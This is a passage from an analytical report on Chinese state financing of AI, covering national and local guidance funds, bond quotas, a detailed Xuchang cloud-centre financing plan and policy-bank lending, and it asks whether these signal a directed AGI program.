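More investments have appeared since the tally. In November, Sina's *国家人工智能产业基金等入股识渊科技* (2026) reported that the AI fund had become a shareholder in Shiyuan Technology in Shenzhen, again without giving a price. The 5.4 billion yuan is best treated as a minimum, and the fund's apparent slowness is weak evidence of low urgency. That slowness is even weaker evidence about secret work, since a partnership whose direct stakes appear in public registers would be a strange way to fund it.

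The fund's size is more informative than its pace of spending. Its entire 60 billion yuan, meant to last 13 years, is only slightly more than DeepSeek raised in one round. Even if the manager had already spent all of it, the fund would have contributed only modestly to the cost of frontier AI. A directed program would need much more money from other sources.

### Other central funds

The AI fund is one of several national funds that invest in AI and are accountable to different sponsors. Sina's comparison covers the first three funds in this table, and *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) describes the last.

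| Fund | Started | Capital | Sponsors | Investments | Share in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China Internet Investment Fund | 2017 | 100 billion yuan planned, 30.1 billion paid in | Internet regulator and finance ministry | 100 companies | At least 36% |
| China Mobile's fund | 2022 | 26 billion yuan | China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator | 58 | About 74% |
| National AI fund | 2025 | 60.06 billion yuan | Industry and finance ministries | About 16 | 100% |
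| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan of state money, 1 trillion intended | Planning commission and finance ministry | 27 at launch | Not published |

The China Internet Investment Fund shows that a fund's announced size can far exceed the money it receives. Fortune's *China Has Reportedly Launched a Huge $14.6 Billion Internet Investment Fund* (2017) covered the launch, but more than nine years later the fund's backers have paid in less than a third of the planned amount. The fund behaves much like a patient commercial investor. In 2018 it led a 600 million yuan funding round for Unisound, a speech-recognition company, and waited seven years for it to list in Hong Kong. Chinese commentary then called Unisound the exchange's "first AGI stock", but that label is better evidence of what was fashionable in 2025 than of what the fund thought it was buying in 2018.

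China Mobile's fund has more obvious commercial motives. It invests in companies whose technology China Mobile can use, and in some cases develops products with them afterwards. Its 74% AI share depends on a generous definition of AI that includes quantum technology and robots. Without the nine quantum companies, the share would be about 59%.

If Beijing were steering these funds towards AGI, their portfolios should overlap most at the frontier laboratories. In Sina's lists, the clearest overlap is at two robot companies. Galbot, which makes humanoid robots, has money from all three funds, and Unitree has money from two. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear only under the AI fund. State investors also buy into the laboratories separately. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, presents Moonshot's new state shareholders as part of a "strategic national move", but these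 shareholders include a Beijing AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state group and a state-owned telecoms company. State investors taking small stakes in the same popular start-up may be following a central instruction, or each may simply want a share.

The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund is the furthest of the four from an AGI program, despite having the largest target. Officials announced it in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines, and Nover reported it as a fund for cutting-edge technology including AI. When it began operating that December, the planning commission listed its focus areas as chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces and aerospace. It invests mainly in seed, start-up and early-to-middle-stage companies. It plans to invest for ten years and sell its holdings over the next ten, and the finance ministry says it will judge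 the fund by policy results and proper conduct more than by short-term profit.

To draw in outside capital, the national fund invests in three regional funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong-Hong Kong area, which in turn invest in smaller sub-funds. There were 49 sub-funds at launch. Wang notes that private venture firms typically run the sub-funds and that each layer adds its own demands, so a 20-year horizon at the top can shrink to three to five years by the time a company gets the money. The central government chooses the broad fields, but regional and private managers pick most of the companies. This structure suits finding promising young firms in many industries but is a poor way to drive a single project to a deadline.

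## Local government guidance funds

Most of China's guidance funds belong to provinces, cities and districts. In April 2026 the southern city of Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) AI fund, a third the size of the National AI fund. Song (2026), in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, reports that the city wants to become a global hub for "vertical" AI models, which are built for a particular industry. It plans to develop hundreds of them and to attract or cultivate more than 10,000 companies that apply AI. Companies owned by Guangzhou's government already managed more than 500 funds at the end of 2025. Nearly 200 of these, with over 160 billion yuan in total, had AI as one of their main investment areas. That total is more than two and a half times the size of the National AI fund, although much of the money can go to other industries.

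Other local funds are far smaller. In May 2026 Nankai, a district of Tianjin, set up an AI fund with 1 billion yuan, according to Taibo's *Tianjin Nankai District Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Innovation Industry Fund established* (2026). Its only named backer is a state-owned investment company.

### From a city budget to a company

Money that a city sets aside for AI usually goes through several stages before it reaches a company. City leaders and the finance bureau make the first decision. Under Fujian province's 2025 fund rules, for example, the government's share can come from the general public budget, the budget for land sales and special bonds, or the state capital budget. The officials involved typically change posts every three to five years, as Wang explains, so they want progress they can point to at their next review, and they can point to a fund as soon as they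 announce it.

The money then goes into a parent fund, which invests in other funds, called sub-funds. In Shanghai, one state-owned company manages three parent funds, for chips, biomedicine and AI. Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that 53 organisations applied in the latest round and that the parent funds selected 17 sub-funds, six of them for AI.

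A parent fund's manager has to satisfy the city and avoid losing public money. Fujian tells its departments to stay out of investment decisions and not to pick projects, but practice varies. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, CSET, 2021) cites a 2019 survey in which government departments had final approval over investments at 29% of guidance funds and sat on the investment committee at 25%.

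The sub-fund's manager then has to find other investors. Shanghai's AI parent fund is putting about 1.57 billion yuan into its six sub-funds, whose expected total size is 5.8 times that, or about 9 billion yuan. The managers therefore have to raise 4.8 yuan elsewhere for each yuan from the parent fund. Chinese officials call this other money "social capital", a term that covers money from state-owned companies and banks as well as private money. In four provincial funds in Shandong, Luong and colleagues report, the government and provincial state-owned companies supplied more than 80% of the capital. Adding the size of a parent fund to the size of its sub-funds also counts the parent fund's contribution twice.

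The private firms that run many of the sub-funds want to earn fees and sell their investments at a profit before the fund closes. Local reinvestment rules also require them to put part of the money into the sponsoring city or bring in companies that will. According to Luong and colleagues, a consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 found that many required managers to invest half their money locally. A few years earlier, 70% had been normal. Shanghai Observer counts 44 candidate projects for the six new AI sub-funds, all in Shanghai.

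The company that receives the investment sells shares to the sub-fund and may have to open an office or a factory in the city. It will probably also sign the usual redemption clause, promising to buy back the shares if it misses a target. According to Wang, the founder is personally liable in about two thirds of cases. China's Supreme People's Court has advised that investors must demand a buyback within six months of a missed target, which gives them a reason to act quickly.

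Local reinvestment rules also make this chain poorly suited to a crash program, because they stop cities from pooling their money in the best laboratories. Nankai's fund would probably struggle to justify backing DeepSeek in Hangzhou unless DeepSeek opened a branch in Tianjin. A government that wanted to use local funds to build AGI would have to exempt some of them from these rules. But it could also pay for AGI in some other way, so the chain is better evidence of the purpose of local funds than of everything Beijing might be doing.

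### What the funds bought

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced where guidance-fund money ended up in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They combined two commercial databases of investment deals with Tianyancha, a company registration database covering about 80 million firms. Because 73% of the money went into other funds first, they followed each investment through up to four layers of ownership until they reached a company that makes or sells something. This linked more than 90% of the money to specific firms. Their data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies, up to mid-2023.

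A keyword search of business descriptions in the company register produced a list of about 1.4 million AI firms. The keywords included "machine learning" and "neural networks", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation", so a company that automates warehouses could count as an AI firm.

The study's best-known figure, $912 billion, covers all the industries the funds invest in, not only AI. Beraja and colleagues call it money "invested" in one place and "total capital" in another. The second description is probably right, because the sum is close to what other sources say guidance funds had raised by then. AI firms received $184 billion from government funds between 2000 and 2023. This money went to 9,623 firms, fewer than 1% of the AI firms in the register, although SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, gives the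 impression that 1.4 million shared it. The average was about $19 million per firm, though a few firms may have received much more.

AI firms accounted for 23% of the money that government funds invested and 21% of the money that private funds invested. If the state had been using these funds to push AI well beyond what the market wanted, the gap should have been wider. The small gap is only modest evidence against such a push, since private investors may have chosen AI partly because the state favoured it.

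Government funds were spread much more widely than private ones. Beraja and colleagues compared each province's share of fund capital with its share of AI firms. Rich provinces had a larger share of private fund capital than of AI firms, while many poor provinces had almost no private fund capital. Government fund capital was spread roughly in line with AI firms, and the provinces that had a disproportionately large share of it were poorer ones. In those provinces, funds from a company's own locality also supplied a larger share of state investment.

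Government funds also backed weaker firms, judging by their earlier software output. Before anyone invested, the average privately backed firm had made three times as many major AI software products as the average state-backed firm. State-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023, but privately backed firms still had more software in total.

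The study also found that among 4,115 AI firms with both government and private investors, the government invested first about 71% of the time. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the firm directly than when the state's money had come through another fund. The difference was largest for firms with little software to judge them by. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a direct state investment signals to private investors that a firm is promising and fits the policy environment.

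The study describes patterns in who invested in whom, which don't show that state money caused the growth or drew in the private money. Both the funds and the firms had a choice about these investments, and local officials may have used knowledge that isn't in any database to pick companies that would have grown anyway. Fast percentage growth is also easier from a low base, and the number of software products is a weak measure of their quality.

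The 71% figure also leaves out firms that private investors never joined. By the study's counts, about 5,500 of the 9,623 state-backed AI firms, or 57%, had no private venture investor. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the money, and they warn that giving officials so much discretion invites corruption.

Even if the signalling effect is real, it probably matters least for the companies most relevant to AGI. DeepSeek and Moonshot don't need a district government's backing to attract investors. The data also end months after ChatGPT's release, which is too early to show how local funds responded to large language models.

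### Announced funds and working funds

Government funds are widespread in China, but *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, The China Quarterly, 2023) reports that most guidance funds were short of their targets in 2021 and had yet to invest. Funds in the east and centre were more likely to have reached their targets than those in the west and north-east. More than half of the funds that had invested were in the east.

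Wei and colleagues interviewed investors to explain the regional gap. One private-equity executive said that rich coastal provinces such as Zhejiang could arrange up to 70% of a fund's target, while some northern provinces put up no more than 10% and left the managers to raise the rest. Leading investment firms can raise money elsewhere and tend to avoid the restrictions on government money, so the firms that accept it are often those least able to attract other investors. These explanations come from only five interviewees, all in Beijing, but the data on the regional gap come from a large database.

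A map of announced funds exaggerates how evenly AI money is spread. Poorer provinces have many funds relative to the number of AI firms they host, but many of those funds hold less money than announced or have nothing to invest in.

A fund can falter when its sponsor leaves, as happened in Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west. Chen Min'er, a rising politician close to Xi Jinping, became governor in 2013 and chose big data as the province's new industry. In 2016 the provincial capital and an insurance-industry fund set up a Big Data Industry Fund, which they expected to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. Chen moved to another post in July 2017. Wei and colleagues found no investments by the fund as of 2021. Chen's departure is probably not the whole explanation, because Guizhou also had few local businesses that needed data services. But Wei and colleagues report that new leaders often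 neglect their predecessors' funds and start their own.

Luong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from hundreds of Chinese documents published between 2014 and 2020. They found duplicate funds, inexperienced managers and money that never reached a company. They also cite a 2018 report which found that nearly three quarters of guidance-fund investments went to companies in the expansion or mature stage. This seems inconsistent with the weak AI firms in Beraja and colleagues' data, but the 2018 report covered all industries and measured a company's stage, not its software. Despite these faults, Luong and colleagues thought the funds were very likely better than the cash handouts and direct state ownership that China might otherwise have used.

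### How one signal produces many funds

Chinese localities often fund the same industries at the same time, as they did recently with humanoid robots. In guidelines published in November 2023, the industry ministry called the robots a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities then issued their own plans and set up their own funds, as Wang describes, and private investors followed. Companies working on embodied AI raised about 50 billion yuan across 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025. Within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market.

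Local officials have reasons to copy one another. Their promotion depends partly on progress in fields Beijing has named. A government researcher quoted by Luong and colleagues says local governments also see each new field as a way to get more money from the central government. Copying is also safer. A former senior official told a Chinese outlet that state-owned investors carry little political responsibility for losses in a guidance fund, because they were following government policy. They may be blamed for the same losses in an ordinary commercial fund.

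Luong and colleagues cite a market research firm's report that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. Some fund managers then invested in businesses that barely qualified as AI companies. A fund with "AI" in its name may therefore spend much of its money outside AI.

Separate city funds can look like a national program when they are added together. If fifty cities each announce a 2 billion yuan fund in the same year, the total is 100 billion yuan and a chart of announced AI funding will rise sharply, even though each city made its own decision, for its own companies, and the money is not pooled.

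Copying also affects how an analyst should weigh the number of funds. Suppose a new local AI fund is 1.2 times as likely if Beijing is running a directed AGI program as it is under ordinary industrial policy. Ten independent funds would then raise the odds of a directed program by a factor of about six (1.2 to the tenth power). But if all ten cities are responding to the same announcement from Beijing, the odds should rise by a factor of little more than 1.2, because the last nine funds would have followed under either hypothesis. An analyst would therefore learn more from reading the announcement closely than from counting the funds that followed it.

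### The case for a coordinated division of labour

Some scholars see more central design in these funds. Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, argue that guidance funds keep the state "in the driving seat". Central and provincial plans set the industries, state-owned companies supply much of the capital, and geographic conditions spread innovation while leaving the centre in control. They see competition between localities as part of the method, since Beijing can let provinces try different approaches, adjust its policy to what works, and avoid the political damage of local failures. Li and Ban describe loose steering by several levels of government rather than Beijing's command of each investment, and they judge the results flawed but good enough.

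The essay in American Affairs makes a related case about AI. Beijing has the universities and several leading model developers, Shenzhen makes robots and electronics, and inland provinces supply land and power for data centres. Part of this is clearly central planning, since in 2022 the planning commission launched a scheme to send computing work from the coast to eight national hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheap energy.

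The same essay also has some of the best evidence against central design. Provinces that found a useful role did so without instructions from Beijing, because their resources and existing industries suited some kinds of work and ruled out others. Elsewhere, officials mostly crowded into the same fields. In July 2025 Xi complained that local projects always came down to AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and asked whether every province had to develop them. He would have had little reason to ask if he had assigned each province its role.

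Beijing probably chooses the fields, lets localities choose the projects, and then tries to fix the resulting problems. The data-centre hubs are an exception, because Beijing does coordinate some infrastructure.

Even a well-coordinated division of labour would not show that the goal is AGI, since the same arrangement would suit electric cars. It would be much stronger evidence if the separate parts served a single project, but Guizhou's data centres don't seem to. The province has more than fifty, whose users include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and NetEase. American Affairs estimates that their combined AI computing power equals about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a quarter of what the American company xAI has at a single site in Memphis. Guizhou became a computing centre after its big data fund stalled, but established companies from the coast made most of the investment.

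### Beijing's new rules

In January 2025 the central government issued its first national guidance on these funds, the General Office of the State Council's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025). *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨, 2025) quotes He Jie, a national political adviser, on the problems that prompted it. He said the funds' investments overlapped heavily, attracted too little outside capital and even hindered a unified national market.

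The rules no longer allow governments to set up funds to lure companies from elsewhere, and the State Council encourages them to reduce or drop local reinvestment requirements. In principle, one government should not have two funds for the same industry. Counties need approval from a higher level of government before they start a new fund. Sub-funds should normally invest directly in companies, to avoid long chains of funds. Evaluators should not judge a manager on the profit or loss of a single project or year, which ought to make risky research easier to finance.

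A year later, the planning commission and three other ministries added more detailed measures. Each province must draw up a list of fields for its funds to invest in, file it with the planning commission and change it no more than once a year. The measures warn against "blindly following trends". A scoring system released the same day bases 60% of a fund's score on policy conformity, according to Huanqiu's *四部门重磅发文,政府投资基金力挺新质生产力* (2026). The favoured fields include generative AI, but also humanoid robots, quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The scoring system may undermine the warning, because officials who lose points for straying from the national list have one more reason to choose the same fields as everyone else.

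The central government issued guidelines in June 2026 that tightened the rules again (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds*, 2026). 王 (2026) explains in *从扩规模到提质量*, an analysis for the credit-rating agency Dagong, that counties and districts should now in principle set up no new funds, and that local governments must merge similar existing ones. Regulators also plan to write rules for redemption clauses.

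Local practice seems to be changing slowly. In May 2025 Xiamen's city government announced measures to carry out the January rules, including a 5 billion yuan fund for biomedicine, AI and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. The city said it would rank the fund's partner firms partly by the projects they brought to fruition, and use the ranking to decide which ones got more public money. If Xiamen counts mainly projects in Xiamen, the ranking would in effect be a local reinvestment rule. A year after the rules came out, *新规破解科创投资痛点* (张, 2026), a report for the rating agency Lianhe, still described severe overlap in the industries local funds chose.

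If the rules work, China will have fewer and larger local funds, with more freedom to invest outside their own region. The government's stated reasons are mainly duplication, waste and hidden local debt, and the rules apply to biomedicine funds as much as to AI funds. Mergers alone should therefore count as very weak evidence that China is prioritising AGI, though foreign analysts could easily mistake them for a move towards a concentrated AGI effort.

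If the Party's central leadership or the State Council has given separate instructions on where a particular fund should invest, those instructions take priority over the 2026 measures. Chinese regulations often contain such exceptions, so the presence of this one means little. But it would give Beijing a ready legal basis for directing local funds to a single laboratory or computing cluster, and an instruction to do so would be strong evidence of a directed program.

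## Local debt and spending outside the main budget

A Chinese city can build a computing centre while recording little of the cost in its general public budget. It can do this in at least seven ways, and cities used the main ones for roads, housing and industrial parks long before they used them for AI.

| Instrument | How it helps pay for a computing centre | Where the cost appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
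| Financing vehicle | A company owned by the city borrows and builds | The company's accounts |
| Special-purpose bond | The province borrows for a named project | Government-managed funds budget |
| Ultra-long special treasury bond | The central government borrows and passes money down | Government-managed funds budget |
| Cheap land | The city provides a site below its market value | Lower income from land |
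| Electricity discount | The centre pays less for power | The accounts of whoever bears the discount |
| Computing voucher | The city covers part of a company's bill for rented computing | Usually a broad budget heading, in later years |
| Lease by a state-owned operator | A telecoms company rents space and so promises income | The operator's running costs |

Financing vehicles are the oldest of these. Kwan, in *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*, dates them to the 1990s, when local governments needed money for infrastructure. A city gives a company cash or land, and the company borrows against it. Some vehicles later became investors. Hefei Construction Investment began buying stakes in companies in 2008 and required struggling firms to move production or headquarters to Hefei in return for its money.

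Provinces sell special-purpose bonds, which are official debt. Cities spend much of the money, and the projects it funds are supposed to repay the debt from their own income. These bonds don't count towards the official deficit (Chen, 2026, *Chinese Localities Sell Record USD576 Billion of Bonds in First Four Months*). The central government also borrows outside the deficit by selling ultra-long treasury bonds, which usually run for 20 years or more.

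Support through land and power is harder to trace, because it may involve no payment. In Qingyang, a computing hub in the western province of Gansu, the government began in 2022 to acquire farmland, forest and orchards for a computing park, according to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a multilateral lender. AIIB has proposed $410 million of financing for low-carbon infrastructure at the park. If the deal goes ahead, an analyst will probably find the money listed under green infrastructure, although its purpose is to let data centres expand.

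Vouchers cost the budget money, but they can also help repay a bond. A start-up uses its voucher to rent computing from the city's new centre, and the centre uses the rent to pay its debts.

Leases can put several companies between the owner of a server and its user. Hongjing Technology, a listed company that used to build "smart city" systems, now sells computing services, which include renting AI servers from others and subletting them to customers. Its auditor, Huaxing, told the Shenzhen exchange in 2025 that computing had grown from 15% of Hongjing's revenue in 2023 to 91% in the first half of 2025. Adding up the spending of every company in such a chain would count the same servers more than once.

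### The 2026 quotas and the share for AI

Beijing set 2026 quotas of 4.4 trillion yuan for special-purpose bonds and 1.3 trillion yuan for ultra-long treasury bonds, the same as in 2025, according to MNI's *China Keeps Fiscal Expansion Similar To 2025* (2026). Together the quotas are about 13 times the central government's science budget. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how much of this borrowing goes to computing or AI.

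Local governments spend much of their special-purpose bond money on things other than construction. In the first eleven months of 2025, they sold roughly 4.5 trillion yuan of new special-purpose bonds and used 1.4 trillion of it for hidden debts and overdue bills, according to *Most of China's Local Bond Funds Go to Debt Repayment* (Chen, 2025). More than 500 billion yuan went into land reserves. Trivium China's *Spending on land buybacks crowded out infrastructure investment in 2025* (2026) argues that this left less money for infrastructure.

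The available breakdowns don't separate computing from other projects. For January to April 2026, Chen gives 28% for municipal and industrial-park infrastructure, 19% for transport, 13% for affordable housing, 12% for land, 10% for social services and 7% for farming and water. The remaining 11% is about 146 billion yuan, nearly three times what DeepSeek raised in its first outside round. Computing centres could be in that remainder or could equally be under industrial parks, so the breakdown gives neither a minimum nor a useful maximum for spending on them.

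Spending from ultra-long treasury bonds is also hard to trace to AI. Of the 1.3 trillion yuan in bonds, 800 billion is for major national projects. *China Issues Second Batch of Key Projects for 2026* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the second batch gave 216.8 billion yuan to 336 projects. The list included AI infrastructure, along with underground pipes, farmland and universities, but Zhu doesn't give the amount for AI.

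Another 91.5 billion yuan went to more than 6,700 equipment projects in 16 fields, including electronics, medical care and lifts in old apartment blocks. The headline of SMM's *NDRC Issues $91.5B in Special Bonds* (2026) puts a dollar sign on the yuan figure, overstating the sum almost sevenfold.

Some bond money also goes into guidance funds. Beijing first allowed this in 2025, and by November local governments had disclosed 82.5 billion yuan of such bonds (Chen, 2025, *Chinese Localities Issue Nearly USD12 Billion Special Bonds for Gov't Investment Funds*). That is more than the whole National AI fund, although the money can go to many industries. Adding bond sales to fund sizes would count this money twice.

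### A cloud centre in Xuchang

Individual projects are much better documented than the totals. Provinces list the projects that each bond pays for, and a 2026 list from Fujian's finance department includes single plots of land. Some cities also publish a full financing plan.

Xuchang, a city in the central province of Henan, planned an "edge cloud" centre costing 610 million yuan (about $85 million). Edge computing means processing data close to the people and machines that use it. The city's finance bureau published a plan with detailed accounts (许昌市财政局, 2025). The borrower is a digital-economy company founded in 2021, which the bureau owns through a city investment group.

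| Source of money | Million yuan | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New special-purpose bonds, July to September 2024 | 358.0 | 59% |
| Older special-purpose bonds, moved from other uses | 26.6 | 4% |
| Loan from the Postal Savings Bank | 120.0 | 20% |
| The company's "own funds" | 105.4 | 17% |

The money in the last row may come from the city after all, because the plan's cash-flow table lists the same 105.4 million yuan as "fiscal funds". The city also pays the bond interest from its budget during construction. Some of the cost therefore appears in a budget, but someone reading only the budget would be unlikely to connect it with computing.

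The older bonds date from 2018 and 2020, and the 2020 bond was originally for social programs. In December 2024 the city moved the remaining money from both to the cloud centre. Counting only new bonds sold in 2024 would leave out this money, and classifying the 2020 bond by its title would label it as social spending.

Very little of the equipment list is for AI. Servers with GPUs cost 11.5 million yuan, or 1.9% of the total, while general-purpose cloud servers cost 268 million yuan. The list also covers storage, firewalls, data migration and consulting. There appear to be 20 GPU servers with eight chips each. Half use Nvidia's V100, from 2017, and half use its T4, from 2018. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in November 2025 that training large foundation models takes clusters of ten thousand chips. Xuchang's 160 older chips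 could run or adjust small models.

The income forecast is optimistic. The company expects 2.98 billion yuan over 14 years, of which 793 million would remain after running costs, or 1.25 times the 634 million it owes its lenders. Nearly four fifths of the income would come from only 100 of the 600 racks, which the company hopes to rent out as cloud servers for 1.9 million yuan a year each. It calculated that price by averaging eight quotes from Alibaba's cloud service, assuming ten servers to a rack and taking off about 30%.

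If costs stayed the same, an income shortfall of just over 5% would use up the margin. Even on the company's forecast, the centre will earn about 23 million yuan in its first year of operation and owe nearly 50 million, mainly because the 2018 bond falls due. The company plans to cover the gap with a 35 million yuan advance.

The main tenant is China Mobile, whose Xuchang branch agreed to rent 300 racks at 8,700 yuan a month each. A software company from Fujian agreed to take another 100. For the cloud servers, the plan lists 15 prospective customers, including a hospital, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and the surveillance company Hikvision, whose listed needs include "large-model training". Two of the 15 had signed letters of intent, and the rest had signed nothing.

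Local support for land and power is hard to judge even for this centre. The land costs 1.86 million yuan, which may reflect a discount or just a small site. The company expects to pay the ordinary provincial rate for electricity, 0.61 yuan per kilowatt-hour. If the city later arranged a price 0.1 yuan lower, the centre would save about 2.5 million yuan a year, and five years of those savings would be worth more than all its GPU servers.

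The plan is a forecast made before the centre's expected completion in June 2025, so it can't show whether the centre opened on time, how full it is or what the tenants run there. China Mobile could bring in its own AI chips, which wouldn't appear in the city's figures. But the 600 racks are designed for 4.8 megawatts in total, which would limit tenants to perhaps three or four thousand modern AI chips.

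Xuchang's centre therefore fits industrial policy well but barely fits a directed AGI program. However, it is only one of the country's many computing centres, and a city with a much larger cluster might publish less about it.

### Labels that hide AI and inflate it

An analyst searching bond records for AI projects would easily find the Xuchang centre, because its plan mentions AI many times. Counting the whole centre as AI spending would give 610 million yuan, about 53 times the cost of its GPU servers. That multiple slightly exaggerates the overcount, since AI servers also need a building and power, but most of the centre would exist without them.

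Broader labels overstate AI spending more. The National Data Administration said in 2025 that it would use ultra-long treasury bonds for "data infrastructure". The Star's *China earmarks special bonds for data infrastructure* (2025) reports that the term covers networks, security systems and data-exchange facilities as well as computing. In 2026 Shanghai's planning commission allocated 149 million yuan of ultra-long bond money to subsidies for "digital and smart products". The subsidies went to 377 companies that had given shoppers discounts on consumer electronics.

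The same vague categories can also hide real AI spending. A substation built for a large training cluster might be recorded as industrial-park infrastructure, and the cluster under "new infrastructure" with 5G masts. A keyword search would miss both. Overcounting and undercounting don't cancel out predictably, so a national total based on these labels could be far too high or far too low.

### The campaign against hidden debt

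Hidden debt is money that local governments effectively owe but don't report as their own, mostly because a financing vehicle borrowed it. The finance ministry put it at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023. The IMF, which uses a much broader definition of financing vehicles, put their debt at 64.4 trillion on the same date and 71.4 trillion two years later, according to *China's budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026) by BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute.

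Beijing has been replacing hidden debt with official bonds since 2024. It also wants financing vehicles to stop borrowing for governments and become commercial investors in industry, according to *2025年城投行业"十大"热词盘点* (2026), a review by the rating agency China Chengxin (中诚信国际). The agency's review of the third quarter of 2025 reports stricter approval of new borrowing by city construction companies and tougher accountability for hidden debt.

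These rules give local officials a reason to favour computing centres, which have paying tenants and so can be presented as businesses, unlike roads without tolls. Computing centres also match national policy. Some cities would probably build them under these rules even if their leaders had no interest in AI, so the number of centres is a poor measure of Beijing's ambitions.

The campaign has mixed effects on what outsiders can see. Official bonds come with project lists and sometimes detailed plans, which loans to financing vehicles often lack. But China's legislature heard in 2026 that more than 80% of financing vehicles no longer counted as such, and BOFIT reports that IMF experts fear weaker oversight of companies that leave the official list. Xuchang's plan states that its borrower is not a financing platform with unresolved hidden debt, but the city wholly owns the company, which borrows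 to build what the city wants.

Beijing is also giving up some control over which projects get bonds. Since December 2024 it has let selected regions approve their own projects, and in April 2026 it added four more regions, including heavily indebted Chongqing, according to Caixin's *China Expands Fast-Track Bond Pilot for Local Governments* (2026). A government steering these bonds towards one AI project would have little reason to give up that control. But it could still pay for such a project in some other way, a caveat that also applies to guidance funds.

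### Secrecy or disorder

Some gaps in local accounts may be concealment, but local finance also produces gaps when nobody is hiding anything, and these may look the same to a foreign analyst.

Xuchang's plan has plenty of ordinary mistakes. It gives one bond's interest rate as 2.32% in one table and 2.23% in another, and the construction money still to be raised as both 484.64 and 486.46 million yuan. These are probably typing errors. A bond table from Shenzhen's housing bureau (深圳市住房和建设局), *2024年--2025年末4403 深圳市发行的新增地方政府专项债券情况表*, lists several bonds under "other fields" and shows no income from them so far. One of these is partly for public rental housing, so such entries aren't necessarily suspicious when they appear for a computing project.

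Shenzhen's Longgang district published a tender for AI and general-purpose servers that bases its requirements partly on the needs of "potential" customers. If a buyer doesn't yet know who will use the servers, the lack of a named user isn't a sign of secrecy.

Local governments sometimes withhold information deliberately. In August 2025 Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, released a three-year plan for its computing industry with a note that it had deleted parts before publication. The note doesn't indicate what those parts covered. They could concern military users, but they could as easily be companies' commercial details or targets the district didn't want to be held to.

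The best way to tell secrecy from disorder would be to compare computing centres with other projects. Careless accounting should affect sewage works and housing about as often as computing centres. If a city published complete plans for its sewage works but nothing for its largest computing centre, secrecy would become more likely. The case for secrecy would be stronger if several cities began leaving out the same details, such as the chips and the tenant, on the same date, because carelessness would not produce the same change in different places at once.

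Records that disappear after publication while the rest of the website stays up would also suggest secrecy, as would an exemption from the follow-up reports that other bond projects have to file. An audit that criticised a project for missing paperwork would be evidence against secrecy, since the government would be unlikely to publicise gaps it had created on purpose.

Analysts can check power supply without relying on the accounts. A cluster of 100,000 modern AI chips needs well over 100 megawatts, more than 20 times the capacity of Xuchang's racks, and a grid connection of that size is hard to hide. If analysts found one at a site with no bond plan, no named tenant and no company reporting the investment, disorderly bookkeeping would be a poor explanation. They would still have to rule out a private company that hadn't disclosed the project.

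## State bank lending and central bank relending

The Postal Savings Bank, one of China's six large state-owned commercial banks, provided a fifth of the money for Xuchang's cloud centre. Banks hold about 90% of Chinese financial institutions' assets, according to MNI's *PBOC To Boost Tech Loans Via Structural Tools*, so a government that wanted to finance AI on a large scale would probably use them.

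Unlike the commercial banks, which take deposits and have to make a profit, China's three policy banks finance government priorities. China Development Bank lends mainly for infrastructure and industry, the Export-Import Bank supports trade, and the Agricultural Development Bank works mostly in rural areas. All three can borrow cheaply from the central bank. In September 2026 the central bank cut the rate on these loans from 1.75% to 1.5% and extended them to "six networks", according to Xinhua's *China's central bank announces enhanced financial support for economy* (2026). Computing is one of the six, along with water, power, telecoms, underground pipes and logistics.

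Most of China Development Bank's work has little to do with AI. It lent 440.6 billion yuan for infrastructure in the first four months of 2026, including transport, energy, water and information systems, according to 央视网's *国开行：前4月发放4406亿元贷款支持基础设施建设* (2026). Over more than two years to the end of May, it also lent 213.3 billion yuan for new equipment, and nearly 70% of that went to upgrading traditional industries, according to Xinhua's *China Development Bank loans 213.3 bln yuan for tech transformation, equipment upgrades* (2026).

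One of the equipment loans helped to build an AI computing centre in Xianyang, in the north-western province of Shaanxi. 央视新闻's *国开行：已累计发放技术改造和设备更新贷款2133亿元* (2026) says the centre is suitable for training large models. Its planned computing power is 300 petaflops, of which 160 are running, and more than 40 customers have signed up. An Nvidia H100 chip provides about one petaflop at the precision commonly used for training, so the finished centre would match roughly 300 H100s, which is too little computing power for the customers sharing it to train frontier models.

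### Loans that serve as project capital

Banks usually lend for a construction project only if its owners put in some of their own capital. Many Chinese projects stall because the owners can't raise it. In 2025 Beijing created "new policy-based financial instruments" that let the policy banks supply part of the owners' share.

Suppose a data centre costs 1 billion yuan and its owners must provide 200 million. If they have only 120 million, a policy bank can put in the other 80 million, and commercial banks can then lend the remaining 800 million. The policy bank has paid 8% of the cost, but officials may announce the full 1 billion.

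The real figures have about the same proportions. The policy banks put 800 billion yuan into projects in 2026, up from 500 billion in 2025. *8000亿新型政策性金融工具已投放* (杜, 2026) gives the total cost of the 2026 projects as more than 11.5 trillion yuan, so the banks' money covered about 7% of it.

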